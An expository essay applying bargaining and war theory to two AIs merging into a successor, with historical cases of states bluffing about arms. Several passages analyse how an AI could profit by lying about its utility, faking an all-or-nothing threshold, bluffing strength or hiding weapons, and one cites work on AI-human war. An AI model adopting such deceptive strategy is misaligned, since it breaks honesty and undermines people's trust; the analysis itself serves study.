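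In standard theory, looking bold helps a bargainer in fewer cases than is commonly thought. Rausser and Simon (2016), in *Nash bargaining and risk aversion*, show that the advantage depends on attitudes to breakdown and to bad deals. Suppose a bargainer gets 90 per cent of its possible utility from the first tenth of the universe, and its utility rises in a straight line from there, so it is risk neutral among shares above a tenth. Against an opponent with linear utility, Nash's rule gives it only that tenth. A bargainer with square-root utility is more risk averse about every gamble among those larger shares, but gets a third against the same opponent. The first bargainer does badly because it is desperate for a deal and gains little from a larger share.

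A's claims about small shares therefore matter most. If A expects to get about half of the universe, it gains nothing by claiming that it would risk a 70 per cent share for a chance at 90. It has to persuade B that a small share would be worth little to it, and the threshold claim is the extreme version of this.

In some mergers, A does better by claiming to be cautious. Volij and Winter cite a 1982 result by Roth and Rothblum that, when agreements can include lotteries, a bargainer may be worse off if its opponent becomes more risk averse. For example, suppose the successor can't split its efforts, so a draw commits it to A's goal with probability p and to B's otherwise. If A and B don't merge, each keeps a fifth of the universe. If both report linear utilities, Nash's rule maximises (p − 0.2)(0.8 − p), which gives p = 0.5. Now A claims that 26 per cent of the universe would satisfy it completely.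 Its fallback of 20 per cent then looks worth 0.2/0.26, or 0.77, and the rule sets p halfway between 0.77 and 0.8, at about 0.78. Because the draw could leave A with nothing, which is worse than no deal, a cautious A would need very good odds to accept it.

If the successor could divide the universe, the same claim would leave A with 26 per cent. So A has to know whether the merger will be a split or a lottery before it can decide which way to lie. Martin Osborne reaches a related conclusion from a bargaining model with incomplete information, in which a person may want to appear more risk averse than he is.

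### Reports with no restriction on shape

Crawford and Varian's theorem assumes that each side may claim only to be risk neutral or risk averse. Gómez's objection to this limit matters most when the successor can't use lotteries. His assumed fallback is a coin toss for everything, which takes place whenever the set of reported utility pairs isn't convex.

His main example has two goods, but everyone ranks bundles of them in the same way, so we can treat them as one resource. Two bargainers, Ann and Ben, divide it. Ann's true utility is the square root of her share, and Ben's equals his share. If both are honest, Nash's rule gives Ann 1/3 and Ben 2/3. If they may lie but must report concave functions, Ben's best report is the truth and Ann's is to claim to be as tolerant of risk as he is, so they split the resource equally. The restriction therefore favours Ann, because Ben is already as tolerant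 of risk as a concave function allows.

When any increasing function is allowed, Ann's share can be anything from 1/4 to 1/2. Any efficient division that both like at least as much as the coin toss is an equilibrium, and Gómez proves that no other division is, apart from the coin toss itself. The coin toss is worth 1/2 to each of them. Ann values a guaranteed quarter equally, since the square root of 1/4 is 1/2, and Ben values a guaranteed half equally. The honest division of 1/3 and 2/3 lies within the range.

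Committing first helps. Suppose Ben irrevocably reports a utility function that reaches 1/2 only at a share of 3/4. Nash's rule guarantees him half of his maximum reported utility, so any agreement must give him at least 3/4. Ann can accept a quarter or provoke a coin toss that is worth no more to her. If she commits first, she can secure a half but no more, because Ben would prefer the coin toss to a share of less than half. Two AIs in this position would race to fix their reports, and if both committed to greedy reports at once, they would end up with the coin toss.

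Allowing lotteries removes most of the gain from pretending to want all or nothing. Volij and Winter note that if two risk lovers bargain over a dollar and can agree on lotteries, Nash's rule gives each an even chance of the whole dollar, however much they love risk, so neither gains by claiming to love it more.

### Two AIs that each need 60 per cent

Threshold claims can be true, so refusing to believe them is not an adequate response. In an example Dai gave in 2008, one AI wants paperclips and the other wants staples. Each gets 1 unit of utility if at least 60 per cent of the accessible universe becomes its item, and 0 otherwise. They can't both succeed, and splitting the universe equally gives each of them 0, the same as a ruinous war.

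A successor that added the two AIs' utilities would pursue whichever goal was more likely to succeed, even if the difference were tiny, so the AI with the worse prospects would refuse to merge. Dai thinks this AI should agree only if the merger gives it close to a 50 per cent chance. But a successor that maximises expected utility can never value a coin toss between two goals more than the better goal, because the value of the toss always lies between their values. He concluded that two rational AIs might agree to merge only into one that standard decision theory calls irrational, and that the standard idea of rationality may be too narrow for agents that represent groups.

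Tossing the coin before building the successor would avoid the difficulty, because the successor would then have a single goal and would not have to act irrationally. Applying Nash's rule at the moment of signing also leads to a coin toss. Every fixed division gives at least one AI nothing, so the product of the AIs' expected gains is 0. If the paperclip AI instead wins a draw with probability p, the product is p(1 − p), which is highest when p is one half.

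Now suppose that the staple AI really has its threshold, while A wants paperclips in simple proportion to its share and only pretends to need 60 per cent. During the negotiation A turns down half of the universe and accepts 60 per cent, exactly as an honest all-or-nothing AI would. The staple AI could try to expose A by offering a choice between half for certain and a 70 per cent chance of getting 60 per cent. An honest threshold AI takes the gamble. A can take it too, giving up 0.5 − 0.42 = 0.08 of the universe in expected share, and will do so if it hopes to win more than that later by keeping up the pretence. A would give up even less in small tests beforehand, and those would reveal little about whether it needs 60 per cent of everything.

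If the successor can use lotteries, the staple AI doesn't need to know. When A is honest, Nash's rule gives the staple AI its 60 per cent with probability 5/6, and A gets the other 40 per cent in that case and everything otherwise. A's expected share is 5/6 × 0.4 + 1/6 = 0.5. When A lies, they toss a coin and the winner gets at least 60 per cent. Both have said that the remaining 40 per cent is useless to the loser, so the successor may well waste it, which leaves A with an expected share of 0.3. If the successor always gave the remainder to the winner, or always to the loser, A's expected share would be 0.5, the same as when it is honest. The lie would benefit A only if it could expect more than half of the remainder.

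Banning threshold claims would be worse. If the merging rule accepted only concave reports, a lying A could no longer claim a threshold and would get the half it could have had by being honest. But an AI that truly needed 60 per cent could do no better than claim to be risk neutral, and against an honest opponent with linear utility it might well get half for certain. Half is worth nothing to it, so it would have no reason to prefer the merger to a war it had any chance of winning.

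## Exaggerating or hiding strength and resolve

Besides lying about what they want, A and B can lie about what would happen if they fought instead of merging. Each can misstate its strength or its resolve, which we can treat as small losses from fighting. Political scientists study both because these lies help explain why states go to war when both would have been better off with a settlement.

### The deals that both sides prefer to war

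Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argues that because fighting is costly, both sides would have done better to agree beforehand on whatever division a war leads to. To explain a war between rational states, we have to explain why they didn't.

In Fearon's model, A and B divide something of size 1, such as a territory. A wins a war with probability p, and the winner takes everything. The war costs A an amount a and B an amount b, in the same units as the prize. A therefore expects p − a from fighting and B expects 1 − p − b. A prefers any deal that gives it more than p − a to war, and B prefers any deal in which A's share is less than p + b. Both prefer every deal between these two points, which Fearon calls the bargaining range. Its width is a + b, the total cost of the war, so such a deal exists whenever war costs anything.

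Fearon's example is two people dividing $100. Each can pay $20 to fight for all of it at even odds. Fighting is worth $30 on average, so both do better with any split from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31. In the war between the paperclip and thumbtack AIs, the range for A is 0.48 to 0.68. The result requires that neither side loves risk and that the prize can be divided. Fearon thinks side payments, lotteries or links to other issues can usually make a prize divisible.

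Disagreement about the odds can make the range disappear. If both people are sure that they would win the $100, each expects $80 from fighting, and no split gives both of them that much. But on the usual definition of rationality, two rational agents disagree about the odds only if they have different information. They could then share what they know, agree on the odds and find a deal. A could also ask B whether it would fight over a given demand. Ignorance alone therefore doesn't explain war. Fearon's explanation is that each side wants a good deal as well as peace, and so has a reason to lie when the other asks.

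### A rival that may be weak or strong

Suppose A doesn't know how strong B is. B wins a war with probability 0.3 if it is weak and 0.6 if it is strong, and war costs each side 0.1. A weak B expects 0.2 from fighting and accepts any share of at least that. A strong B expects 0.5 and accepts nothing less. A expects 0.6 from fighting a weak B and 0.3 from fighting a strong one.

As in Fearon's model, A makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. A should offer either 0.2 or 0.5, because anything in between gives a weak B more than it needs and still doesn't satisfy a strong one. The table shows what A gets.

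| A's offer to B | B is weak | B is strong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0.8 (B accepts) | 0.3 (B fights) |
| 0.5 | 0.5 (B accepts) | 0.5 (B accepts) |

If A thinks that B is weak with probability q, the low offer is worth 0.8q + 0.3(1 − q), or 0.3 + 0.5q. That is more than 0.5 when q is above 0.4. At q = 0.5, A expects 0.55 from the low offer, so A makes it. This isn't a miscalculation, even though half the time the offer leads to a war that wastes 0.2. Fearon proves a similar result for a rival with unknown costs of fighting. If A's own costs are low enough, its best demand carries some risk of war.

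B could try to prevent the war by telling A how strong it is. But if A believed such claims, a weak B could get 0.5 instead of 0.2 by claiming to be strong. Both types would therefore claim to be strong, and A would learn nothing. Fearon proves this in a model where B can announce anything it likes before A makes its demand. In any equilibrium in which A doesn't choose its demand at random, A makes the same demand whatever B announces, and the risk of war is the same as if B had said nothing.

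In this game, A bears the whole loss. A strong B gets 0.5 whether A offers it that or B fights for it, so B gains nothing by proving its strength. At q = 0.5, A would expect 0.65 if it knew B's type, which is 0.1 more than it expects without knowing.

### When no rule keeps the peace

A might do better under some other procedure, such as one with a mediator or several rounds of offers. By the revelation principle, we only need to consider rules under which B reports its type honestly. If one of these rules always avoids war, it must give a weak B and a strong B the same share on average, because otherwise the type with the smaller share would claim to be the other without risking war. A strong B won't accept less than 0.5, so a weak B also gets at least 0.5, and A gets at most 0.5.

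A can instead refuse and fight whichever B it faces. It then expects 0.6q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.3q, which is more than 0.5 when q is above two thirds. Above that point, A would reject any rule that always keeps the peace. Letting A commit before it sees the terms doesn't help, because A would still compare 0.5 with what it expects from war.

Between 0.4 and two thirds, whether there is a war depends on the bargaining procedure. A and both types of B would do at least as well with an even split as by fighting, so a mediator who could propose only that split would keep the peace. But if A can make a final offer, it does better by offering B 0.2 and risking war.

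Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, prove the general result for every procedure in which either side can always refuse and fight. When the sides know each other's costs but not each other's strength, no procedure always avoids war if the total cost of war is below a critical value. This value is the strongest possible A's average chance of winning minus A's average chance against the strongest possible B. In the example, A's average chance is 0.7q + 0.4(1 − q) and its chance against a strong B is 0.4, so the critical value is 0.3q. The total cost of war is 0.2, which is less than 0.3q when q is above two thirds.

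If war costs at least the critical value, some procedure keeps the peace. Fey and Ramsay add that a third party could make up a shortfall. At q = 0.9, A expects 0.57 from fighting and a strong B expects 0.5, so an outsider would have to contribute 0.07 to satisfy both. Two AIs that together controlled everything would have no outsider to contribute.

### Lying about resolve

Secret resolve causes less trouble than secret strength. Suppose A knows that B would win a war 40 per cent of the time but doesn't know what war would cost B. A resolute B loses nothing by fighting, so it accepts no less than 0.4 of what is at stake. A reluctant B would lose 0.3 by fighting, so it accepts 0.1. War costs A 0.1. If A can make a final offer, it offers 0.1 whenever it thinks B is more than 25 per cent likely to be reluctant, and this leads to war if B is resolute. A reluctant B would benefit from seeming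 resolute, so A again ignores what B says about itself.

This time a peaceful rule always exists, whatever A believes. It gives each side its known chance of winning, 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. A expects only 0.5 from war, so it prefers the deal, and B can't do better by fighting even if it loses nothing by going to war.

If B turns out to be reluctant, A's prospects in a war are no better, because A still wins 60 per cent of the time and fighting still reduces its payoff by 0.1. If B turns out to be weak, A's prospects rise from 0.3 to 0.6. A therefore finds war attractive if it suspects that B is weak, but not if it suspects that B is reluctant.

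The peaceful rule works because it ignores what B says about its costs. Fey and Ramsay prove that if each side's costs could be anything from zero upwards, every rule that always avoids war must give each side, on average, a share equal to its chance of winning, however resolute it is. A side with no costs won't accept less, and any other type could pretend to have no costs, so every type must get at least that much. The two sides' chances add up to 1, so nothing is left to reward resolve. More resolute types can do better than less resolute ones only under a rule that sometimes ends in war.

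In theory, hidden strength is a harder problem than hidden resolve, but that may not have been true in human history. Fearon writes that leaders in a crisis very often revise their view of a rival's willingness to fight. He knew of no clear case in which they concluded from a rival's toughness that they themselves were less likely to win.

### What a bluff does to the merger weight

If the successor gives B a share equal to its odds of victory, as in Alexander's story, an honest weak B gets 0.3 and an honest strong B gets 0.6. Each gets 0.1 more than it could expect from war. But a weak B gains 0.3 by claiming to be strong. Lying about resolve gains it nothing, because its costs of war don't affect its share.

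The lie can gain B more if the merger uses the odds as weights in a weighted sum of utilities. Suppose each side's utility is the square root of its share. B then gets about 16 per cent of the universe with a weight of 0.3 and about 69 per cent with a weight of 0.6. With linear utilities, the same lie would move B from nothing to everything, and A would refuse to merge.

Lies about resolve work under the Nash bargaining rule because the rule takes account of what each side expects from war. If both utilities are linear, B's share equals its chance of winning plus half the difference between A's costs and B's. The costs are equal in the example, so B gets 0.3 if weak and 0.6 if strong, as before. If a weak B convinces A that war would cost B nothing, B's share rises from 0.3 to 0.35. Overstating its strength by one percentage point gets B one more percentage point of the universe, and understating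 its costs by the same amount gets it half a point. Strength has the larger effect because a stronger B also lowers A's expected payoff from war.

The rule can deter the bluff by making claims of strength risk war, much as Myerson's mediator lets some good sales fail. Suppose B gets 0.3 if it admits weakness, and 0.6 if it claims strength and war is avoided. Claims of strength must then lead to war three times in four. A weak B that lies expects 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.3, the same as if it were honest. A strong B expects 0.525, still more than the 0.5 it would get by refusing to negotiate.

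When the shares for admitting weakness and claiming strength are closer together, fewer wars are needed to deter bluffing. If B gets 0.4 for admitting weakness and 0.5 for claiming strength, only one claim of strength in three has to end in war. B can't get more than 0.4 for admitting weakness, because A expects 0.6 from fighting a B that it knows is weak. At q = 0.7, the risk of war under this rule is 10 per cent, compared with 30 per cent if A makes its own best offer. But the rule works only if the two sides really do fight that often. When they are due to fight, both know that B is strong and that an even split would be at least as good for each of them as war, so they will be tempted to settle. If a weak B expects them to settle, it will bluff.

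### Claims that cost something

Fearon argues that A can learn from a signal only if a weaker B would be unwilling to send it. Spending resources isn't enough under the rule that sets shares by the odds of winning. A weak B would spend up to 0.3 to pass for strong, while a strong B gains only 0.1 by merging instead of fighting, so any expense large enough to deter the bluff would also deter an honest B. A risk of war works better because war is much worse than the merger for a weak B (0.2 instead of 0.6) and only slightly worse for a strong B (0.5 instead of 0.6). This is why Fearon thinks rational states may deliberately run a real risk of war to show that they would fight.

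According to *Signaling strength with handicaps* (2022), a state can also signal strength by deliberately making itself less effective in combat, and this can reduce the risk of war even if the state demands as much as before. The signal works if stronger states fight better with the handicap than weaker ones do. An AI might do the equivalent by disabling some of its weapons in full view of its rival.

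Talk can still be informative, though. In Fearon's model, the side making the offer takes everything saved by avoiding war. Trager (2013), *How the scope of a demand conveys resolve*, analyses a similar model in which both sides share those savings, and finds that a larger demand does make a state look more willing to fight. A large demand doesn't guarantee a good outcome in this model, so a state reluctant to fight has something to lose by making one. *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy*, also by Trager, finds that claims that carry no direct penalty can be informative when two issues are at stake. If B says which of two galaxies it would fight for, it may weaken its claim to the other, much as a fixed budget of points discouraged exaggeration. Both results concern resolve, and neither shows that A could learn B's odds of winning just by asking.

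### Pretending to be weak

The same B may sometimes want to look weaker than it is. It may want to surprise A, since a rival that expects an easy war prepares less. It may also have a capability that disclosure would ruin, such as knowledge of a flaw in A's defences that A could fix. Fearon notes that Japan couldn't have explained to Russia in 1904 how it planned to win without making victory less likely. B might also want A to make a bad offer, so that B has a chance to fight a favourable war.

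Slantchev's *Feigning Weakness* (2010) models the conflict between these reasons and the wish for a good deal. Slantchev wanted to explain why China secretly moved more than 300,000 troops into North Korea in 1950, when it presumably wanted to deter the United States from taking over the country. In his model, the side whose strength is secret makes a demand. Its rival can accept or fight, and can pay to prepare before fighting. Preparing is worth the money only against a strong opponent.

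We can apply this to our example by making surprise matter. Suppose preparing for war reduces A's payoff by 0.03. A weak B wins 30 per cent of the time whether or not A has prepared. A strong B wins 60 per cent of the time if A has prepared and 90 per cent if it hasn't. War still reduces each side's payoff by 0.1, so a strong B expects 0.5 from war if A has prepared and 0.8 if it hasn't. A thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that B is strong.

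In the equilibrium that Slantchev describes, a weak B asks for 0.46. A strong B asks for 0.73 two-thirds of the time and otherwise asks for 0.46, as if it were weak. Only one in ten of those asking for 0.46 is strong, so A doesn't prepare. In one version of the equilibrium, A accepts this demand 80 per cent of the time and otherwise fights unprepared. If B asks for 0.73, A knows that B is strong, prepares, and fights 88 per cent of the time. A strong B expects about 0.53 from either demand.

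When a strong B pretends to be weak, it asks for less than the 0.5 that it could get by fighting openly. It hopes that A will refuse. The pretence benefits B only because A will sometimes do so, which leads to a war worth 0.8 to B. Slantchev describes this as luring the opponent into fighting.

If preparing reduced A's payoff by 0.06 instead of 0.03, A would need more evidence of B's strength before it prepared. A strong B would then pretend to be weak three times in four. But B could ask for 0.52 and be sure that A would accept, so it would be settling for a safe deal rather than setting a trap. Slantchev also finds that feints become rarer as surprise becomes more valuable, because A has more to lose by being caught unprepared. A therefore prepares on weaker suspicion, and B must ask for less to avoid raising it.

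In the merger, then, A can't conclude that its rival is weak just because the rival hasn't shown its strength. Slantchev points out that the only side with a reason to clear up the uncertainty may prefer not to.

But hiding strength hurts B if the merger goes ahead. If shares equal the odds of winning, a strong B that seems weak gets 0.3 instead of 0.6, and the successor inherits its hidden weapons. Fighting openly, which is worth 0.5 to B, would be better than signing. B should therefore hide its strength only if it expects the talks to fail, or wants them to. But a strong B that would rather merge can't simply reveal everything, because the talks might still fail after A has learned how to defend itself.

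### What AI researchers have taken from these models

Fearon's second explanation for war is the commitment problem, in which the sides can't trust each other to keep a bargain. A declining state may attack a rising one now because no promise would bind the rising state once it was stronger. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies both explanations to states racing to build superintelligence and argues that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war, mostly because of the commitment problem. A value handshake doesn't address private information, but it could solve the commitment problem if both AIs hand over everything to the successor at once, since neither would be left to break the deal.

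In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Goldstein applies Fearon's model to a conflict between humans and AI systems with roughly human-level power. He thinks the two sides are unusually likely to disagree about who would win. Benchmark scores don't translate into odds of victory, AI systems may behave unpredictably in unfamiliar situations, and there is no record of earlier wars between humans and AIs. Such a war might also be fought in new ways, for instance over control of information rather than territory. Goldstein concedes that both sides might find the outcome equally hard to predict and still agree on the odds, but he expects humans and AIs to analyse the evidence differently, and humans to be overconfident. He also suggests that bluffing may have a larger effect than usual because there is already so much uncertainty.

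Some of this applies to two AIs, which would also have no earlier wars to learn from and might have weapons that nobody had ever used. Other parts, such as human overconfidence, don't. Goldstein doesn't model the effect of bluffing, but our example supports his suggestion. If a weak B wins 10 per cent of the time and a strong B wins 70 per cent, A makes the low offer once it puts the chance that B is weak above 0.25, instead of 0.4. The chance above which no rule can always keep the peace falls from two thirds to one third.

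Higher costs of war have the opposite effect. With the original odds of 30 and 60 per cent, a war that cost the two sides 0.3 or more in total would make a peaceful rule possible whatever A believed. If a losing superintelligence could ruin everything, as Alexander imagines, the costs might be far higher. Even then, a rule that always avoided war would have to give a weak B and a strong B the same share, so the merger weights couldn't depend on B's claims about its strength.

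## What states have gained and lost by bluffing about their arms

States have told both kinds of lie described in the previous section, and in some cases we can now compare what a government claimed with what it had. Germany in the 1930s and the Soviet Union in the 1950s exaggerated their strength. Iraq and Israel left their rivals unsure what weapons they had, and China hid an army.

### Germany's air force

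The Versailles Treaty of 1919 banned Germany from having an air force. German governments secretly evaded the ban for about fifteen years, then in 1935 claimed a larger air force than they had built. *Long Term Deception* (Gordon, 2018), an article in the CIA's journal, treats the concealment and the exaggeration as one deception.

Germany's real air force was small but growing fast. According to *The Luftwaffe*, a history of the force, the aircraft industry employed about 4,000 people in January 1933, and planners found that it could barely produce 1,000 aircraft, mostly trainers, in the first production programme. By the autumn of 1938 it employed 204,100. But Germany depended on imported fuel, and in June 1938 its stocks covered only a quarter of what mobilisation would require, and as little as 6 per cent for aviation lubricants.

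In March 1935 the German government claimed to have an air force superior to Britain's. To support the claim, it staged mass flyovers that included fighters without suitable weapons and transport planes repainted to look like new bombers. It also showed off a hand-built Dornier bomber that had outpaced several foreign fighters, but the production version had smaller engines and was much slower. Officials let the American aviator Charles Lindbergh tour factories and fly German aircraft.

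Lindbergh was convinced, and he told Allied officials that Germany was so strong that any British or French military action would be foolhardy. Gordon writes that Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, took this assessment with him to the Munich Conference in 1938. British officials had believed low estimates of German air strength for years, then switched to inflated ones within months.

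At Munich, Britain and France let Germany take the Sudetenland, a border region of Czechoslovakia. *The German Air Force*, an estimate written soon afterwards, says that claims of German air superiority played a part in forming opinion at the time, though it's hard to know how large a part. Gordon says only that the inflated estimates may have made policymakers reluctant to use force, and Chamberlain had other reasons to avoid war, including a small army and a public that didn't want to fight.

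Nobody exposed Germany's bluff about its air force before the war began in 1939, and by then Germany had much more of the force it had claimed. But fear of German bombers had led Britain to build modern fighters and a chain of radar stations, which helped it defeat the German air force in 1940.

### Soviet bombers and missiles

In the 1950s the Soviet Union had only a few bombers that could reach the United States, and until the end of the decade it had no operational missiles that could. It had fewer than 200 heavy bombers in 1960. By the autumn of 1961 it had about four launch pads for its first intercontinental missile, a huge rocket that took hours to prepare for launch.

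The Soviet Union's exaggeration started with an air show in July 1955. According to a well-known account, ten new heavy bombers flew past foreign guests near Moscow, circled out of sight and came back with eight more, so the guests counted 28. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched the first satellite, Sputnik, that October. Its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, used these real achievements to support false claims about how many missiles it had. In November 1959 he told journalists that one factory had produced 250 rockets with hydrogen warheads in a year.

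American analysts had little to check this against and mostly estimated what Soviet factories could build if they tried.

| When analysts made the estimate | What they estimated | What the Soviet Union had |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1956 | As many as 800 heavy bombers by 1960 | Fewer than 200 |
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 intercontinental missiles on launchers by mid-1961 | About four |
| June 1961 | 50 to 100 launchers | About four |
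| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers | About four |

Khrushchev gained little by bluffing about his missiles. In November 1958 he gave the Western powers six months to agree to leave West Berlin. They stayed, and he let the deadline pass. The bluff may have made Western leaders more cautious, but it also led them to build more weapons. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on the claim that the United States had fallen behind in missiles, and his administration ordered 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

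Photographs exposed the Soviet bluff, first about bombers and then about missiles. In July 1956 the U-2, an American spy plane that flew above the reach of Soviet fighters, photographed nine long-range bomber bases and found none of the new bombers at them. President Eisenhower now had good reason to doubt the bomber claims, but he couldn't say why without admitting to the flights. The U-2s covered too little territory to rule out hidden missiles, and the flights over the Soviet Union stopped when a Soviet missile shot one down in May 1960. That August the first successful American reconnaissance satellite photographed more of the country than all the U-2 flights together. In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, said in a speech that the United States could do at least as much damage after a Soviet attack as the Soviet Union could do by striking first. A year later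 Khrushchev put shorter-range missiles in Cuba, which many historians explain partly as an attempt to make up for his shortage of long-range missiles.

Khrushchev could use his bluff only while others believed it, and it lasted about four years after Sputnik. An AI that exaggerates its strength before a merger needs to be believed only until the two sides have fixed the merger weights and built the successor, so being exposed later might not matter.

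### Iraq's missing weapons

Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and a nuclear weapons programme when it lost the Gulf War in 1991. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the 2003 invasion, concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991 and found no evidence that large-scale production had resumed.

Iraq had carried out much of the destruction of its banned weapons in secret, without the required United Nations supervision, and later couldn't document it. It denied having any such weapons but obstructed the inspectors, who left in 1998. A study of captured Iraqi records, quoted in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008), reports that Saddam Hussein told his inner circle that Iraq had no such weapons but "flatly rejected" a suggestion that the regime remove all doubt, because he thought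 this would encourage his enemies to attack. After his capture, he told the FBI that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weaknesses than about how the United States would react to his keeping the inspectors out.

Doubt about Iraq's weapons may have deterred Iran, which didn't attack Iraq between 1991 and 2003, but there is little sign that Iran planned to. American intelligence agencies judged in October 2002 that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. The inspectors returned in November and found no stockpiles. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003, overthrew Saddam and handed him to an Iraqi court, which sentenced him to death.

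It isn't clear that Iraq was still bluffing deliberately by the end. By late 2002 it was trying to persuade the United Nations that it had disarmed. But it had denied having a biological weapons programme until 1995, when it had to admit to one, so the inspectors had good reason to distrust its later denials. Telling the truth no longer helped, because Iraq couldn't prove it and couldn't expect anyone to take its word.

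Saddam had to contend with two audiences. *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries* models a country in this position, with one adversary inclined to attack if the country is weak and another inclined to attack first if it is building up its strength. Ambiguity can be an equilibrium, depending on how hawkish the adversaries are and how good their intelligence is.

### Israel's undeclared weapons

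Israel is widely believed to have built its first nuclear weapons by 1967, and outside analysts now estimate that it has around 90 warheads. Its governments neither confirm nor deny this, and for decades have said only that Israel will not be the first to introduce nuclear weapons into the Middle East.

Israel's ambiguity about its nuclear weapons deceives few people. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at the nuclear plant at Dimona, gave photographs of it to a British newspaper. Israel's rivals act on the assumption that it has the bomb, so this isn't a bluff about strength in the ordinary sense. *Baliga and Sjostrom on strategic ambiguity and arms proliferation* (2008), a note on a seminar at Columbia University, describes Israel as the most puzzling case of ambiguity, because the usual theory of deterrence implies that a country with such weapons should want everyone to know.

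One explanation is that an announcement would cause problems that shared suspicion doesn't. A press report quoted by Baliga and Sjöström suggests that the policy gives Israel a deterrent without inviting sanctions or encouraging a regional arms race. Israel also kept good relations with the United States, which had pressed for inspections of Dimona in the 1960s and largely dropped the matter after 1969. The policy didn't stop Egypt and Syria from going to war with Israel in 1973, although their main aim was to recover land they had lost in 1967. Unlike the other cases, this one is ongoing, as Israel has kept to the policy for more than half a century.

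### Why a country might refuse to show weapons it has

Baliga and Sjöström model ambiguity both in a country that has no weapons and in one that hides them. A big power, A, faces a small power, B, that starts without advanced weapons. B can pay to develop them, but the attempt may fail. A can't see whether B has tried or succeeded. B can invite inspectors, who cost little and never make mistakes, before A decides whether to attack.

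B doesn't know what sort of leader A has. A dove has no wish to attack, a hawk would attack even if B were armed, and an opportunist would attack only if B were unarmed. A doesn't know whether B is what the model calls crazy, meaning that it might do something like share its weapons with terrorists. The chance of this is small, but inspectors can't rule it out, because they can find weapons but can't tell whether B is crazy.

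A simplified example shows how doubt protects B. Suppose an opportunist would gain 3 by attacking an unarmed B and lose 7 by attacking an armed one. It attacks only if it thinks the chance that B is armed is below 30 per cent. If half of all attempts to develop weapons succeed, B can keep the chance at 30 per cent by trying only 60 per cent of the time. If A could always see whether B was armed, B would be safe from the opportunist only when it had weapons. B would then always try to get them, as long as they were cheap enough, and would be armed 50 per cent of the time instead of 30 per cent.

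An armed B may hide its weapons if A is very afraid that B is crazy. A crazy B values having weapons in peacetime more than a normal one does, so it has more to gain by revealing them if that would prevent an attack. If A expects everyone to keep quiet and B reveals weapons, A therefore concludes that B is probably crazy and becomes more likely to attack. An armed but normal B does better to say nothing. If A weren't very afraid of a crazy B, an armed B would show its weapons to deter opportunists. A would then conclude that any country that showed nothing had nothing, so B's capabilities would always come out.

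The model has one equilibrium in which B always reveals its capabilities and another in which it never does. Hawks and doves prefer the second because B arms less often in it, and knowing whether B is armed wouldn't change what they do. Opportunists may prefer inspections, because they can then learn when it is safe to attack. If weapons are expensive enough, though not so expensive that B would never want them, ambiguity reduces arming so much that even opportunists prefer it. If B wouldn't build weapons even when A could see everything, A gains nothing from ambiguity, and the usual case for inspections holds.

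When A can send B a message first, there may be a third equilibrium. Some opportunists send a tough message, which amounts to a demand for inspections, and everyone else sends a conciliatory one. After a tough message, B always tries to arm, and lets the inspectors in only if it succeeds. A refusal then shows that B is unarmed, and A attacks. In the model, demanding inspections makes B more likely to acquire weapons because A can't promise not to attack if the inspectors find nothing. A conciliatory message makes B less likely to arm, but only if B thinks that few of the leaders who send one are hawks.

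The model's motive for ambiguity fits Iraq better than its account of inspections does. In the model, an unarmed B has no reason to admit inspectors, but an unarmed Iraq did so in 2002. The inspections also didn't settle the question, because the American government didn't accept that finding nothing so far proved Iraq had no weapons. The model assumes perfect inspectors and leaves out prestige, which a country can gain only from weapons that others know about. Baliga and Sjöström use Iraq and Israel as illustrations and don't test the model on a set of cases.

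### China's hidden army

The Chinese army that entered North Korea in 1950 hid for a different reason, to surprise the American-led United Nations forces advancing towards the Chinese border. Slantchev, whose model of feigned weakness starts from this case, writes that the troops marched over mountain roads, camouflaged every man and animal during the day, and had to stand still if an aircraft appeared. Officers could shoot anyone who moved.

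China openly opposed the advance. It issued propaganda statements and sent warnings, some of them contradictory, through a diplomatic channel the Americans were known to distrust. But it made no direct statement to the United Nations and didn't prepare Beijing for air raids or visibly mobilise its economy. American officials decided it was very unlikely to intervene. In late November they still thought no more than about 70,000 Chinese "volunteers" were in Korea, less than a quarter of the real number, facing over 440,000 United Nations troops. On 24 November General MacArthur launched an offensive that he expected to end the war by Christmas.

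The Chinese counter-attack shattered the United Nations advance and drove the UN forces out of North Korea. Secrecy protected the Chinese troops from American air power on the way in and left MacArthur unprepared. But it also removed whatever chance China had of stopping the advance without a fight. The strategist Thomas Schelling, whom Slantchev quotes, thought that an early and conspicuous entry might have persuaded the UN command to settle for what it had already won. The war lasted until 1953 and ended close to where it had started, after well over 100,000 Chinese soldiers had died.

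Japan also kept its military strength secret before its war with the United States. Pyke (2017) finds that American observers had an accurate picture of Japanese air power in the 1920s, when Japan was fairly open and depended on Western help. After the war in China began in 1937, the Americans knew almost nothing about the aircraft, tactics and personnel of the Japanese air services.

### When states choose to show what they have

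China's troops would still have been dangerous if the Americans had known about them, but other capabilities lose their value once the other side understands them. In the 1960s the United States became very good at tracking Soviet submarines that carried nuclear missiles. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) explains that American leaders kept this secret because the Soviet Union could respond by, for example, making its submarines quieter. After a spy ring gave the secret away, the Soviet Union developed countermeasures, and the United States took years to recover some of the tracking ability it had lost.

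But a capability that stays secret can't deter anyone. In *Conceal or Reveal?*, Green and Long (2019) conclude that in long peacetime competitions, a state is more likely to reveal a capability that it could potentially duplicate and that it doubts its rival can counter. Their evidence is an extended case study of American anti-submarine warfare in the Cold War. A single case can show why officials made particular choices, but not how often states reveal or conceal capabilities, or how well either works. In *Article Review 145* (2020), James Holmes of the Naval War College also criticizes Green and Long for saying little about what this history means for submarines today.

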